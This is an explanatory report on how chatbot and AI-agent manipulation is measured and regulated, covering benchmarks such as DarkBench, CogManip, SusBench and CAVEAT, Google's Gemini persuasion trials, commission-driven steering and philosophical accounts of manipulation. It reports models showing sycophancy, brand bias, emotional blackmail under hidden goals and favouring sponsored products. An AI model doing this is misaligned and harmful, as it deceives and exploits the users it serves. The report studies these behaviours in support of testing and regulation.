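Three people checked a sample of 1,680 replies. The paper reports how often they agreed with each judge, and their own rates can be worked out from that. For sneaking, the people and GPT-4o disagreed on 28% of replies. Of the replies that at least one side marked as sneaking, both sides marked 64%. If *x* is the percentage of all replies that both marked, then:

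- *x* ÷ (*x* + 28) = 0.64, so *x* = 49.8
- GPT-4o caught 95% of the replies that people marked, so people marked 49.8 ÷ 0.95 = 52%
- GPT-4o marked the same 49.8%, plus about 25% that people did not, or 75% in all

The human rates are nearly the same when calculated from the other two judges' figures. GPT-4o therefore flagged sneaking in many replies that people considered faithful edits, and it flagged brand bias about twice as often as people did.

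A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 89% of its sycophancy verdicts, but sycophancy was so rare that two raters who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.89 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.27

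A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. All three judges scored at least 0.90 on harmful generation but less than 0.50 on brand bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed about two-thirds of the replies that people had marked as sycophantic. Kran and colleagues also found that it was more lenient than the other judges about brand bias in Google's own models.

The choice of judge could decide whether a company passes a test. If a regulator allowed an average rate of up to 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass with itself as the judge (16%) but fail with Gemini 1.5 Pro (25%) or GPT-4o (30%). The ranking is more stable, since all three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest rate of the 14 models.

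Other evidence also suggests that model judges struggle with manipulation in particular. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 detect manipulative text. Scores ranged from 65.2% to 89.7%, and the models were consistently weak at recognising text that undermines the user's autonomy.

### Is all of it manipulation?

Harmful generation is the hardest category to defend as manipulation, because someone who asks for an essay praising starvation diets and receives one has got what they asked for. Kran and colleagues include it because such content is dangerous and has no benefits, which is a good reason to test for it but not to call it a dark pattern. The judges also agree with people most on this category, so including it makes the benchmark look more reliable on manipulation than it is.

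There is a stronger case for calling sycophancy manipulation, because a chatbot that agrees with a falsehood can leave the user with a false belief. Brand bias resembles disguised advertising, which consumer regulators are already familiar with. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B described Llama when a user asked about the best chatbot available. But a recommendation isn't biased merely because it favours the maker's product, and a judge can't tell whether it is unfair without knowing which product is better.

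DarkBench's "user retention" category has a misleading name. In one example, a user asks the chatbot to talk to them every day. Llama 3 70B says it would be delighted, while Claude 3 Opus explains that it can't commit to that. The user isn't trying to leave, so the category doesn't measure attempts to keep someone from leaving, such as the companion apps' pleas when a user says goodbye. DarkBench also leaves out confirmshaming and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The researchers considered confirmshaming rare and difficult to measure in chatbots, and cancellation a matter for the app, not the model. Leaving out cancellation made sense for a test of models on their own, but a customer-service bot may now handle the cancellation itself.

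The rates also don't measure how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke them. If 2% of real messages resembled DarkBench's prompts and half of those produced a dark pattern, the rate in real use would be 1%, not 48%. It could be higher if other kinds of message also triggered the patterns. The benchmark also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots.

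### Newer models and longer conversations

The models that DarkBench tested are now obsolete. Its direct successor, *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 40 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It has 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English across ten categories. One new category is substantive evasion, or dodging a question while appearing to answer it. Two others, which apply only to models that show their reasoning, cover reasoning that misleads the user and reasoning that makes an answer look more credible than it is.

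The average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest English rate, at about 12%, and Gemma 3 27B the highest, at about 44%. Anthropomorphisation had almost disappeared, at 2.1% in English, but user retention was still 75.2%.

The 48% and 28% rates of dark patterns are not directly comparable, because the categories, prompts and judges all changed. Liu and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges, so a single harsh judge could no longer determine the rate. They also excluded replies in which a model refused to answer, which can make a cautious model look worse. If a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and shows a dark pattern in 30 of the other 60, its rate is 50% if refusals are excluded and 30% if they are counted.

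Both benchmarks score one reply at a time, so they can't detect pressure that builds over several turns. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four-turn conversations. In each conversation, the model advised a simulated user on matters such as shopping, careers or personal troubles. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics.

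The tactics changed as the conversations went on. Vague answers and agreement with the user's mistakes were more common early, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence near the end. A benchmark that tested only one reply would have missed much of the emotional pressure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 was in the lower group despite being one of the most capable models tested, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

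These scores are a poor guide to everyday behaviour, because the test pushed the model to manipulate and the judge to find manipulation. Each model had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge read the model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and had instructions not to give a zero lightly, even for "one extra empathetic sentence". Its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.459, so they account for about a fifth of the variation in people's scores.

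Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o play the users, with an instruction to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot targeted a weakness. They also report that these simulated users' resistance fell sharply as manipulation scores rose, but the same judge scored both. Researchers need to test a tactic on people to find out whether it works.

### Google's experiments on people

Some developers now test for manipulation themselves. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

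Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed it with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Gemini had a secret goal of arguing for one side. It also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation with another. Participants then gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus to support a cause.

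In the policy conversations, a model judge checked Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Both versions of Gemini did better than the cards on three of the four measures. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate made Gemini more effective on some measures.

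People were less likely to adopt the position Gemini argued for when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, since Gemini may have used them when people were already resisting.

Counting tactics is like an interface standard, and measuring changed minds is an effect test. Here the two produced different results, so a rule that limited the number of guilt appeals might not make a chatbot any less influential. The effect test may also count participants who were persuaded by a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy. The results also varied by subject, with Gemini most effective on finance and least effective on health. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US, so a trial in one country would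 not be enough to assess a product sold worldwide.

Google used experiments of this kind before releasing Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more manipulative than a non-AI baseline but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it did not reach the company's alert threshold. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It is meant to give warning of models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could cause severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2026). A chatbot could stay well below the threshold and still flatter users or plead with them to stay.

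An outside test of the same model was much less reassuring. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade users on harmful topics such as radicalisation when asked to. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied only 35% of the time. The two results are compatible because Google measured how well Gemini changes minds, while FAR.AI measured whether it tries to.

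### A watchdog for conversations

A detector can also run during a conversation and warn the user. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one as a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects a dark pattern. The dog names the suspected pattern and asks a question to make the user think again. The detector covers five of DarkBench's categories, but not user retention.

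In one test, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern at ten fixed points in the 28 turns, and participants accepted or rejected its recommendation each time. In one case, it praised a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

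There were 30 people in each of five groups:

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Dark patterns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

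Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly. With no help, half of participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Yet the warned participants flagged hardly any more messages and were no more likely to say afterwards that dark patterns had been present. Across the study, 80% of participants flagged none of the planted patterns.

Flagging measures recognition imperfectly, because someone the dog has just warned has little reason to report the same message. Even so, recognising a pattern didn't reliably help people resist it. Participants flagged anthropomorphisation most often, at 14%, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it. In the earlier streaming-service experiment, people trying to protect their privacy also remained vulnerable to dark patterns. A rule that relies on users to notice manipulation and complain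 would therefore miss most of it.

The compulsory reply was meant as protective friction, but the researchers found no evidence that it helped. With only 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reply may also have distracted people from the recommendation.

The study can't show how much the dark patterns themselves changed people's choices, because every group saw them. Someone who accepted a suggestion after a compliment might have accepted it anyway. The decisions also had no real consequences, so nobody had to pay for the worse hotel.

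The dog's detector, a version of Llama 3.3, agreed with the planned positions of dark patterns on 92% of turns when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable warnings, it raised about 12.8 alerts per person, 4.1 of them on turns where the researchers had planned no dark pattern. Human coders found patterns in only about 2% of such turns, so nearly a third of the alerts were probably false alarms. The warnings may also have put people off some good advice, but the published compliance rates would not show this because they cover only the planned patterns.

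### What can a regulator conclude from a rate?

A single saved conversation can prove that a chatbot is capable of a behaviour. A benchmark can also show whether that behaviour became more common after an update, if the prompts, settings and judge stay the same. It could detect a change like the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. With enough prompts, a regulator could also compare companies.

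The rate of dark patterns in a benchmark alone doesn't show how often real users encounter such patterns or whether the patterns affect them. Regulators also can't compare rates from different benchmarks, or treat every pattern on a researcher's list as illegal.

Honda's lawyers could dispute what the difference between two clicks and one meant, but anyone with a browser could repeat the count. A benchmark score is itself open to dispute, because the company may have changed the model or its private instructions since the test, and a different judge may reach a different verdict. A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing the prompts, the replies and the judge's instructions, and by having people check a sample of the verdicts.

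Publishing the prompts creates another problem, because a company could train its model to do well on them. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train dark patterns out of models. This might produce better chatbots, or only chatbots that behave well on those 660 prompts. A regulator could find out which by keeping some prompts secret, but companies then couldn't run the full test on their own products before release.

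## What changes when an AI agent chooses for the user?

An AI agent with a browser and a payment card can buy something before its user has seen the options, and the user may find out only afterward. Manipulation can occur at two points. A website can steer the agent, much as websites have long steered people, or the agent can steer its user, because it decides which options the user sees.

### Agents on manipulative websites

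In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) planted dark patterns on 55 live shopping, travel and media websites and compared how agents and people dealt with them. A browser extension altered the code of particular pages, such as a product page on eBay, as they loaded. A language model drafted each alteration, and a researcher corrected it until it looked and worked like part of the site. The team made 123 alterations covering nine types of dark pattern, and wrote 313 tasks that led straight to them, such as putting a particular jacket in the basket.

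The researchers told 29 people they were in a simulated shopping experiment and did not mention dark patterns. Afterwards, 25 of them thought the patterns had come from the websites. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

| Pattern | Example | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | An extra fee that appears only after a click | 18% | 8–15% |
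| Preselection | A $99.99-a-year membership already selected | 44% | 13–37% |
| Trick wording | A button reading "I do not want no notification" | 47% | 34–52% |
| Disguised ad | An advertisement that looks like the button for ordering a pizza | 60% | 45–84% |
| Confirmshaming | A refusal that says world events have nothing to do with you | 85% | 83–97% |
| Pop-up ad | A pop-up with a faint close button | 86% | 66–100% |
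| Fake social proof | An invented claim of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
| Forced action | A message implying that you must download the app | 92% | 83–92% |
| False hierarchy | A bold button for a paid trial beside a plain "No thanks" | 100% | 95–100% |

The most effective designs conceal something or rely on inattention, which fits Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that hidden information and trick questions work especially well on people. The agents look worse than people at spotting preselected extras, but each figure comes from only a few dozen trials, and Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and agents on any single pattern. The figures for hidden information probably overstate the failures of both groups, because the extension recorded a failure whenever the concealed text stayed unopened, even if the fee would not have changed the purchase.

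How an agent read a page affected which patterns it avoided. Two of the agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, saw only screenshots and avoided 66% of pop-ups. The other three, which ran on an open-source tool called Browser Use, also read the page's code, where the faint close button was easier to find, and avoided at least 93%. The screenshot-only agents did better on disguised ads, avoiding 84% of them, compared with 45% to 69% for the Browser Use agents. Browser Use sometimes drew a box around the fake button that left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. A page can therefore mislead an agent even when it carries a label that people can read.

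*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns in five categories, including obstruction, which SusBench did not test. It counted abandoning a task as successfully avoiding a pattern. That makes sense for a purchase, but an agent that abandons a cancellation leaves its user paying for the subscription.

### What sways an agent's choice

Shops also influence choices with ratings, prices and slogans, which are not usually considered dark patterns. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models pairs of similar products in two browser tabs and asked them to put the better one in the basket. The researchers varied which product came first and added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the pages. Thirty people faced the same choices.

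A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, but it made most models at least 30 points more likely to choose it, and o4 Mini 81 points more likely. A lower price raised the likelihood by 9 points for people and by 15 to 34 points for 13 of the models. GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product came first nearly every time.

Cherep and colleagues describe agents as strongly biased choosers, but picking the cheaper or better-rated of two products is hardly a fault when the user has expressed no other preference. The agents' response to slogans is better evidence of bias, but they were not consistently more susceptible than people. In the only version of the experiment that people took, a slogan made them 9.9 points more likely to choose a product. Eight models responded more strongly, by up to 37 points, and nine responded less. The effect reached 62 points in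 GPT-4o when the two products had the same rating and price, but people weren't tested in that version and might also have used the slogan to break a tie.

In a smaller test of six models, instructions saying that the user distrusted expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of such slogans.

Sellers can easily exploit these tendencies. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that three models always recommended well-known skincare brands when every product had the same specifications. A rival could end this dominance with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher. It could also do so with authoritative marketing claims, including invented clinical evidence, which had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars.

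As in Carolyn's cafeteria, nobody knows what the right choice was in any of these experiments. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *CAVEAT* by writing requests with a single best product, such as the cheapest laptop above a certain specification. They built nine imitation marketplaces and ran each request with and without eight kinds of steering, including sponsored placement, preselected extras and low-stock warnings. Every fact on the pages was true, and the agent could find it before paying.

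Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without steering and 17.3% with it. This is a stress test, not an estimate of how often shops mislead agents, because it applied all eight kinds of steering at once and never steered agents towards the best product. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, also chose worse under single kinds of steering. It bought the best product in all 60 attempts without steering, but in 38 with sponsored placement alone, 45 with a biased ranking alone, and 50 when only the price was manipulated, by showing part of it late.

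With all the steering on, giving the same model more time to reason raised its success rate from 52% to 90%. This protection disappeared in a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. There, the model made the best purchase in 90% of attempts without steering and in none of 50 with it. Each time it was steered, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Li and colleagues then gave the agent a fixed written record of the request and a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had searched enough, and it succeeded in 80% of attempts.

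### Equal steps for an agent

In Farronato and colleagues' experiment with people, putting "reject all" one click further away cut rejections by about two-thirds. In CAVEAT, GPT-5.6 Sol lost only three of its 60 best purchases when some choices and corrections took extra steps, a loss small enough to be chance. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but an extra click plausibly deters an agent much less than a person. An agent could probably have clicked through Amazon's cancellation process without giving up. The misleading labels would have been a bigger danger, because an agent might click "End Membership", stop there, and tell its user that the membership was cancelled when it wasn't.

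A rule requiring equal steps would still protect everyone who cancels for themselves. But an agent may not search thoroughly even when clicking takes little effort. In the large catalogue, the agent could always open the next page of results easily, but it did not. A marketplace can hide a product from such an agent by listing it on page two, without making any path longer.

A company that wants to keep its subscribers could instead stop the agent from finishing its task. Guo and colleagues had to leave out websites where a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, blocked agents. Li and colleagues imitated the robot checks on real platforms with a page that asked for a six-character code after 12 requests within ten seconds. Only about 1% of attempts triggered this check, which suggests that ordinary shopping rarely does, though a company could make its checks stricter.

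Companies could also ban agents in their terms of use, or deal only with agents whose makers have signed a licence. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect dominant platforms to restrict independent agents however they can. The paper calls for competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to make platforms give authorised agents a direct connection.

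Some identity checks are reasonable. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that an agent usually logs in with its user's own password, so a bank can't tell the two apart or refuse a request that goes beyond what the user authorised. They propose short-lived digital credentials that would show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the agent may do.

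Requiring an agent to prove its authority with a credential would be protective friction at a bank, but an obstacle at a gym that let agents sign people up without one and demanded it only when they tried to cancel. California's privacy agency draws a similar line between deletion requests and opt-outs. The useful comparison is whether an agent can join and leave with the same proof of authority. Even if cancelling took as many clicks as joining, the agent would fail to cancel if the process ended with an instruction to telephone.

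### When the agent makes the shortlist

Someone who asks an agent for a hotel in Lisbon may get back a single name. The agent has searched for hotels, ranked them and discarded the rest, and it may also have selected breakfast and a non-refundable rate. This makes it a choice architect whose work is almost invisible. An inspector can compare the "accept" and "reject" buttons on a screen, but cannot compare the recommended hotel with hotels that were never shown.

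The agent's maker may also earn more from some hotels than from others, which gives it a conflict of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues use the example of Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, introduced in May 2026. It recommends and buys products based on a customer's shopping history, but customers don't learn how it weighs their interests against Amazon's profit margins and advertisers. This shows that Amazon has a motive to steer customers, not that it does so. Owens and Law (2026) report in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that Walmart's chief executive told investors that customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. That doesn't prove steering either, because people who already planned to spend more may be more likely to ask for help.

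An experiment can separate steering from such differences between customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a book to keep. Without steering, about 20% of choices should have been sponsored books. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books; those who noticed no bias scored zero.

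| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

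Placement had little effect on these readers, although it was the strongest influence on the agent in CAVEAT. The readers were swayed by the chatbot's wording instead. A rule about the order of results might therefore help someone who delegates the purchase to an agent more than someone who discusses it with a chatbot and then decides.

The experiment is less informative about harm. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. After Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, but most people who had wanted a sponsored book still wanted it.

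Harm is easier to see when the sponsored product costs more. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in such conflicts, including cases where a sponsored product was more expensive than an otherwise equal alternative. According to Owens and Law's summary, most of the models favoured the sponsored product, even at double the price, and some recommended payday loans. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and found that the preference for sponsored products disappeared in every model when the user added a short request for a comparison table. The table did not solve the problem of harmful products like the loans, and it helps only people who know to ask for it.

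### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but the labels in the e-book experiment did not significantly reduce persuasion. With an agent, disclosure is weaker still, since a user who learns that the agent earns commissions still can't see what it passed over. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore treat the companies that build and run agents as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, must put the client's interests first. Under their proposal, the companies would have to:

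- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- use the data from a task only for that task, unless the user agrees to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in finance

The consent requirement is protective friction, and Genasci Smith and colleagues keep it narrow because an agent that asks permission for everything isn't much use. Under their proposal, the duty would apply only to tasks the user has delegated, starting in sectors such as health and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. It would fall on companies because software can't own assets or pay damages, and it would need new legislation because existing law is unlikely to impose it on them.

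Kapoor and colleagues would change who controls the agent. They distinguish "platform agents", which serve the company that runs them, from "agent advocates", which act only for the user and ideally run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make advocates possible, they call for publicly funded AI models and computing power, and for common standards that let agents from different makers work together. On this view, imposing a duty of loyalty on Amazon's agent would not solve the underlying problem, because Amazon would still control the agent.

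They also raise objections to their own proposal. People may prefer platform agents for their convenience, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. A company that starts by building loyal agents may later find commissions too tempting. More fundamentally, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will stay loyal to its user.

That last point also applies to fiduciary duties, since a company can hardly promise behaviour it can't control. Owens and Law, who work for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reply that a company unable to ensure good faith has made a case against releasing its agent, not against regulating it. This seems right for commissions, because a company can keep them out of the agent's instructions without understanding how the model works. But the argument is too strict if it covers every bad recommendation, since even a loyal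 human travel agent can book a disappointing hotel.

Another objection is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who benefit when the agent steers customers to whatever earns the company the most. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance companies already manage this tension. They are less confident about enforcement through private lawsuits, because the victims won't notice the steering and each will usually have lost very little. "Best interest" is also hard to judge from outside. A more expensive hotel may suit the user better, and a court would have to work out whether the agent chose it for that reason or for the commission.

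### The swap test

A swap test can check whether commissions influence an agent's recommendations, without deciding which hotel is best. The tester repeats the same request with the same hotels, prices and reviews, and changes only the commission that one hotel pays to the agent's maker. An agent loyal to the user should recommend that hotel equally often at either rate.

Suppose a tester runs 400 requests for a three-night stay, once with the Harbour Hotel paying a 5% commission and once with it paying 15%. The invented results are:

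| | Recommended at 15% | Not recommended at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended at 5%** | 150 requests | 18 requests |
| **Not recommended at 5%** | 62 requests | 170 requests |

- Recommended at 15%: 150 + 62 = 212 of 400, or 53%
- Recommended at 5%: 150 + 18 = 168 of 400, or 42%
- Shift: 53 − 42 = 11 percentage points

Agents' answers to the same request vary, so some recommendations will change by chance. If the commission made no difference, the 80 requests where the answer changed would split about evenly, but they split 62 to 18. The standard error of the shift is √(80 − 44² ÷ 400) ÷ 400, or about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the shift is roughly 7 to 15 points.

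The tester can also estimate how much money users lose from the shift. If the Harbour Hotel costs $45 more for the stay than the hotel the agent would otherwise have recommended, users lose about $495 for every 100 requests (11 × $45). A user is unlikely to sue over $45, but over a million requests the total is nearly $5 million. If the two hotels cost the same and suit the user equally well, the commission has only decided between equal options, and a regulator might reasonably care less.

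This is an effect test, and it avoids the cafeteria problem because each request serves as its own baseline. The e-book experiment similarly assigned sponsorship at random so that book quality could not explain the result.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) is a similar test for online travel agencies. One language model, with information about the commissions, wrote a message recommending a trip. A second model played the traveller and rated qualities such as the trip's fit and apparent risk, and a fixed formula turned those ratings into a decision. The message led to a net 11 more acceptances in 143 cases than a plain factual description of the same trip, an increase of 7.69 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points.

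Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote the result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That figure would overstate the effect for ordinary customers, because in the 143 cases the traveller was already close to changing their mind. The messages also differed in form as well as in what their writer knew about the commission, since one was a sales pitch and the other a list of facts. A test that changed only the commission rate might find a smaller effect.

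An agent can also pass a swap test without being loyal to the user. If a company trained its agent on years of bookings that favoured high-commission hotels, the agent might keep recommending them whatever the current commission, so its choices would not shift during the test. The same would happen with an agent that always prefers its maker's own brand. A tester could catch this by swapping the names of two hotels and leaving everything else unchanged.

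The tester must also change the commission everywhere in the company's system, because an agent that never sees the commission rates can still steer users if another program has already sorted the hotels by profit. Outsiders can't make that change on a live service, so a regulator would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to require it.

Finally, the test has to cover the whole conversation, including the assistant's questions. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), an assistant with information about sponsorship questioned the customer, and a separate program without that information recommended one of two products. Asking "How much do you care about a sea view?" favours the hotel that has one, even if the ranking that follows is fair. A mild commercial instruction to the assistant changed none of the selections in Li's 40 simulated cases.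 However, a tester who supplied the customer's preferences in advance would skip the questions and could not detect this kind of steering.

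## Can manipulation be defined by intent when the influencer is an AI?

The swap test can show that a commission sways an agent's recommendations, but not whether anyone wanted it to. The company may have put the preference in the agent's instructions, or the agent may have picked it up in training without the company's knowledge. Many philosophers define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, or fails to care about, and it is not obvious how to apply such definitions to software.

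### Three accounts of what goes wrong

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, quote a version that also requires the influencer to act intentionally and to exploit weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. WhatsApp's hidden instruction not to recommend contacting a regulator is objectionable on this account because users would have no way to tell that something was missing.

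Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation by the state the influencer tries to produce in the target. Manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate" the norms that govern them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle revised in March 2026. A belief violates its norm if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters less to the choice. A companion app can encourage such states without adding a click. "Please don't leave" invites more guilt than closing an app deserves, and "I want to say one more thing" draws attention to something that may not exist.

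Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* instead defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. Klenk's 2024 blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although a transcript of the speech would look blameless. A company that tests several chatbot replies to users who say goodbye, and keeps whichever one holds them longest, is doing much the same thing, even if that reply offers an honest discount.

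The three accounts differ on guilt trips. In an example Klenk borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a holiday in New York but cancels after her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". He isn't hiding anything, so on the first account he hasn't manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues would call an influence coercion when the person notices it and doesn't agree to it, but that seems too strong here, because Janice could still have gone.

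Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the target. Under that account, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, even though he would have done the same to a more trusting customer. Klenk worries that this encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating manipulators. The e-book experiment illustrates the problem, because a warning and "Sponsored" labels made the chatbot's influence less hidden without significantly weakening it.

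Noggle's account has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended it to cover pressure that leads people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. In the 1996 version, the influencer's own view determines what counts as a mistake, so a chatbot with no view about which emotions are suitable could not manipulate anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which an inspector could apply to a message without knowing anything about the chatbot's mind.

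Klenk's account may cover too much. It includes parents who use whatever works to get a small child to bed, which Klenk accepts because manipulation, in this sense, is often permissible. It could also cover much ordinary chatbot output, since developers usually train models to produce replies that people rate highly, not specifically to reveal reasons. Klenk acknowledges this risk and that the account is difficult to turn into a test.

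These accounts can answer the objection raised by Carolyn's cafeteria, where some influence on the children is unavoidable. The encyclopedia entry describes a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. One passenger uses the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the push. Similarly, the lack of a neutral design doesn't make every deliberate use of design acceptable.

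### Four dimensions of AI manipulation

Carroll and colleagues break definitions of manipulation into four dimensions, so that researchers can examine each separately. The table applies the dimensions to a companion app that pleads with its user to stay.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence about the companion app | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Did training reward the system for influencing people? | Whether longer chats earned a higher score | A system may not act on an incentive |
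| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning to have that influence? | Whether the pleas stop when they no longer work | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
| Covertness | How far is the person unaware of the influence? | Whether users know why the companion pleads | Asking people about it can put the idea in their heads |
| Harm | Does the influence leave the person worse off? | Whether users regret the extra time | Someone has to decide what "worse off" means |

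Incentives are the easiest of the four to trace on paper. An analyst can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's action to its effects and on to its reward. If any path from action to reward passes through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to change that mood. Developers can remove the incentive, for example by heavily penalising such influence, or hide it by training the system as if its messages had no effect on mood.

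Measuring harm again requires a baseline. One proposal is to compare people with how they would have changed without the system, but Carroll and colleagues ask what "without the system" means for a recommender. The alternative could be random posts, a competitor's product or no platform at all. If the definition drops harm, however, it could wrongly include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because the program is meant to change what students believe.

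Leaving out intent would make the definition too broad. A system that is still learning may try a manipulative message at random and never send it again. Carroll and colleagues think calling that manipulation would be too lax, even if the message was covert, harmful and rewarded in training. They use "intent" to mean a systematic pattern of such messages and do not suggest that the system has a mind.

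### Would it act the same if the outcome were fixed?

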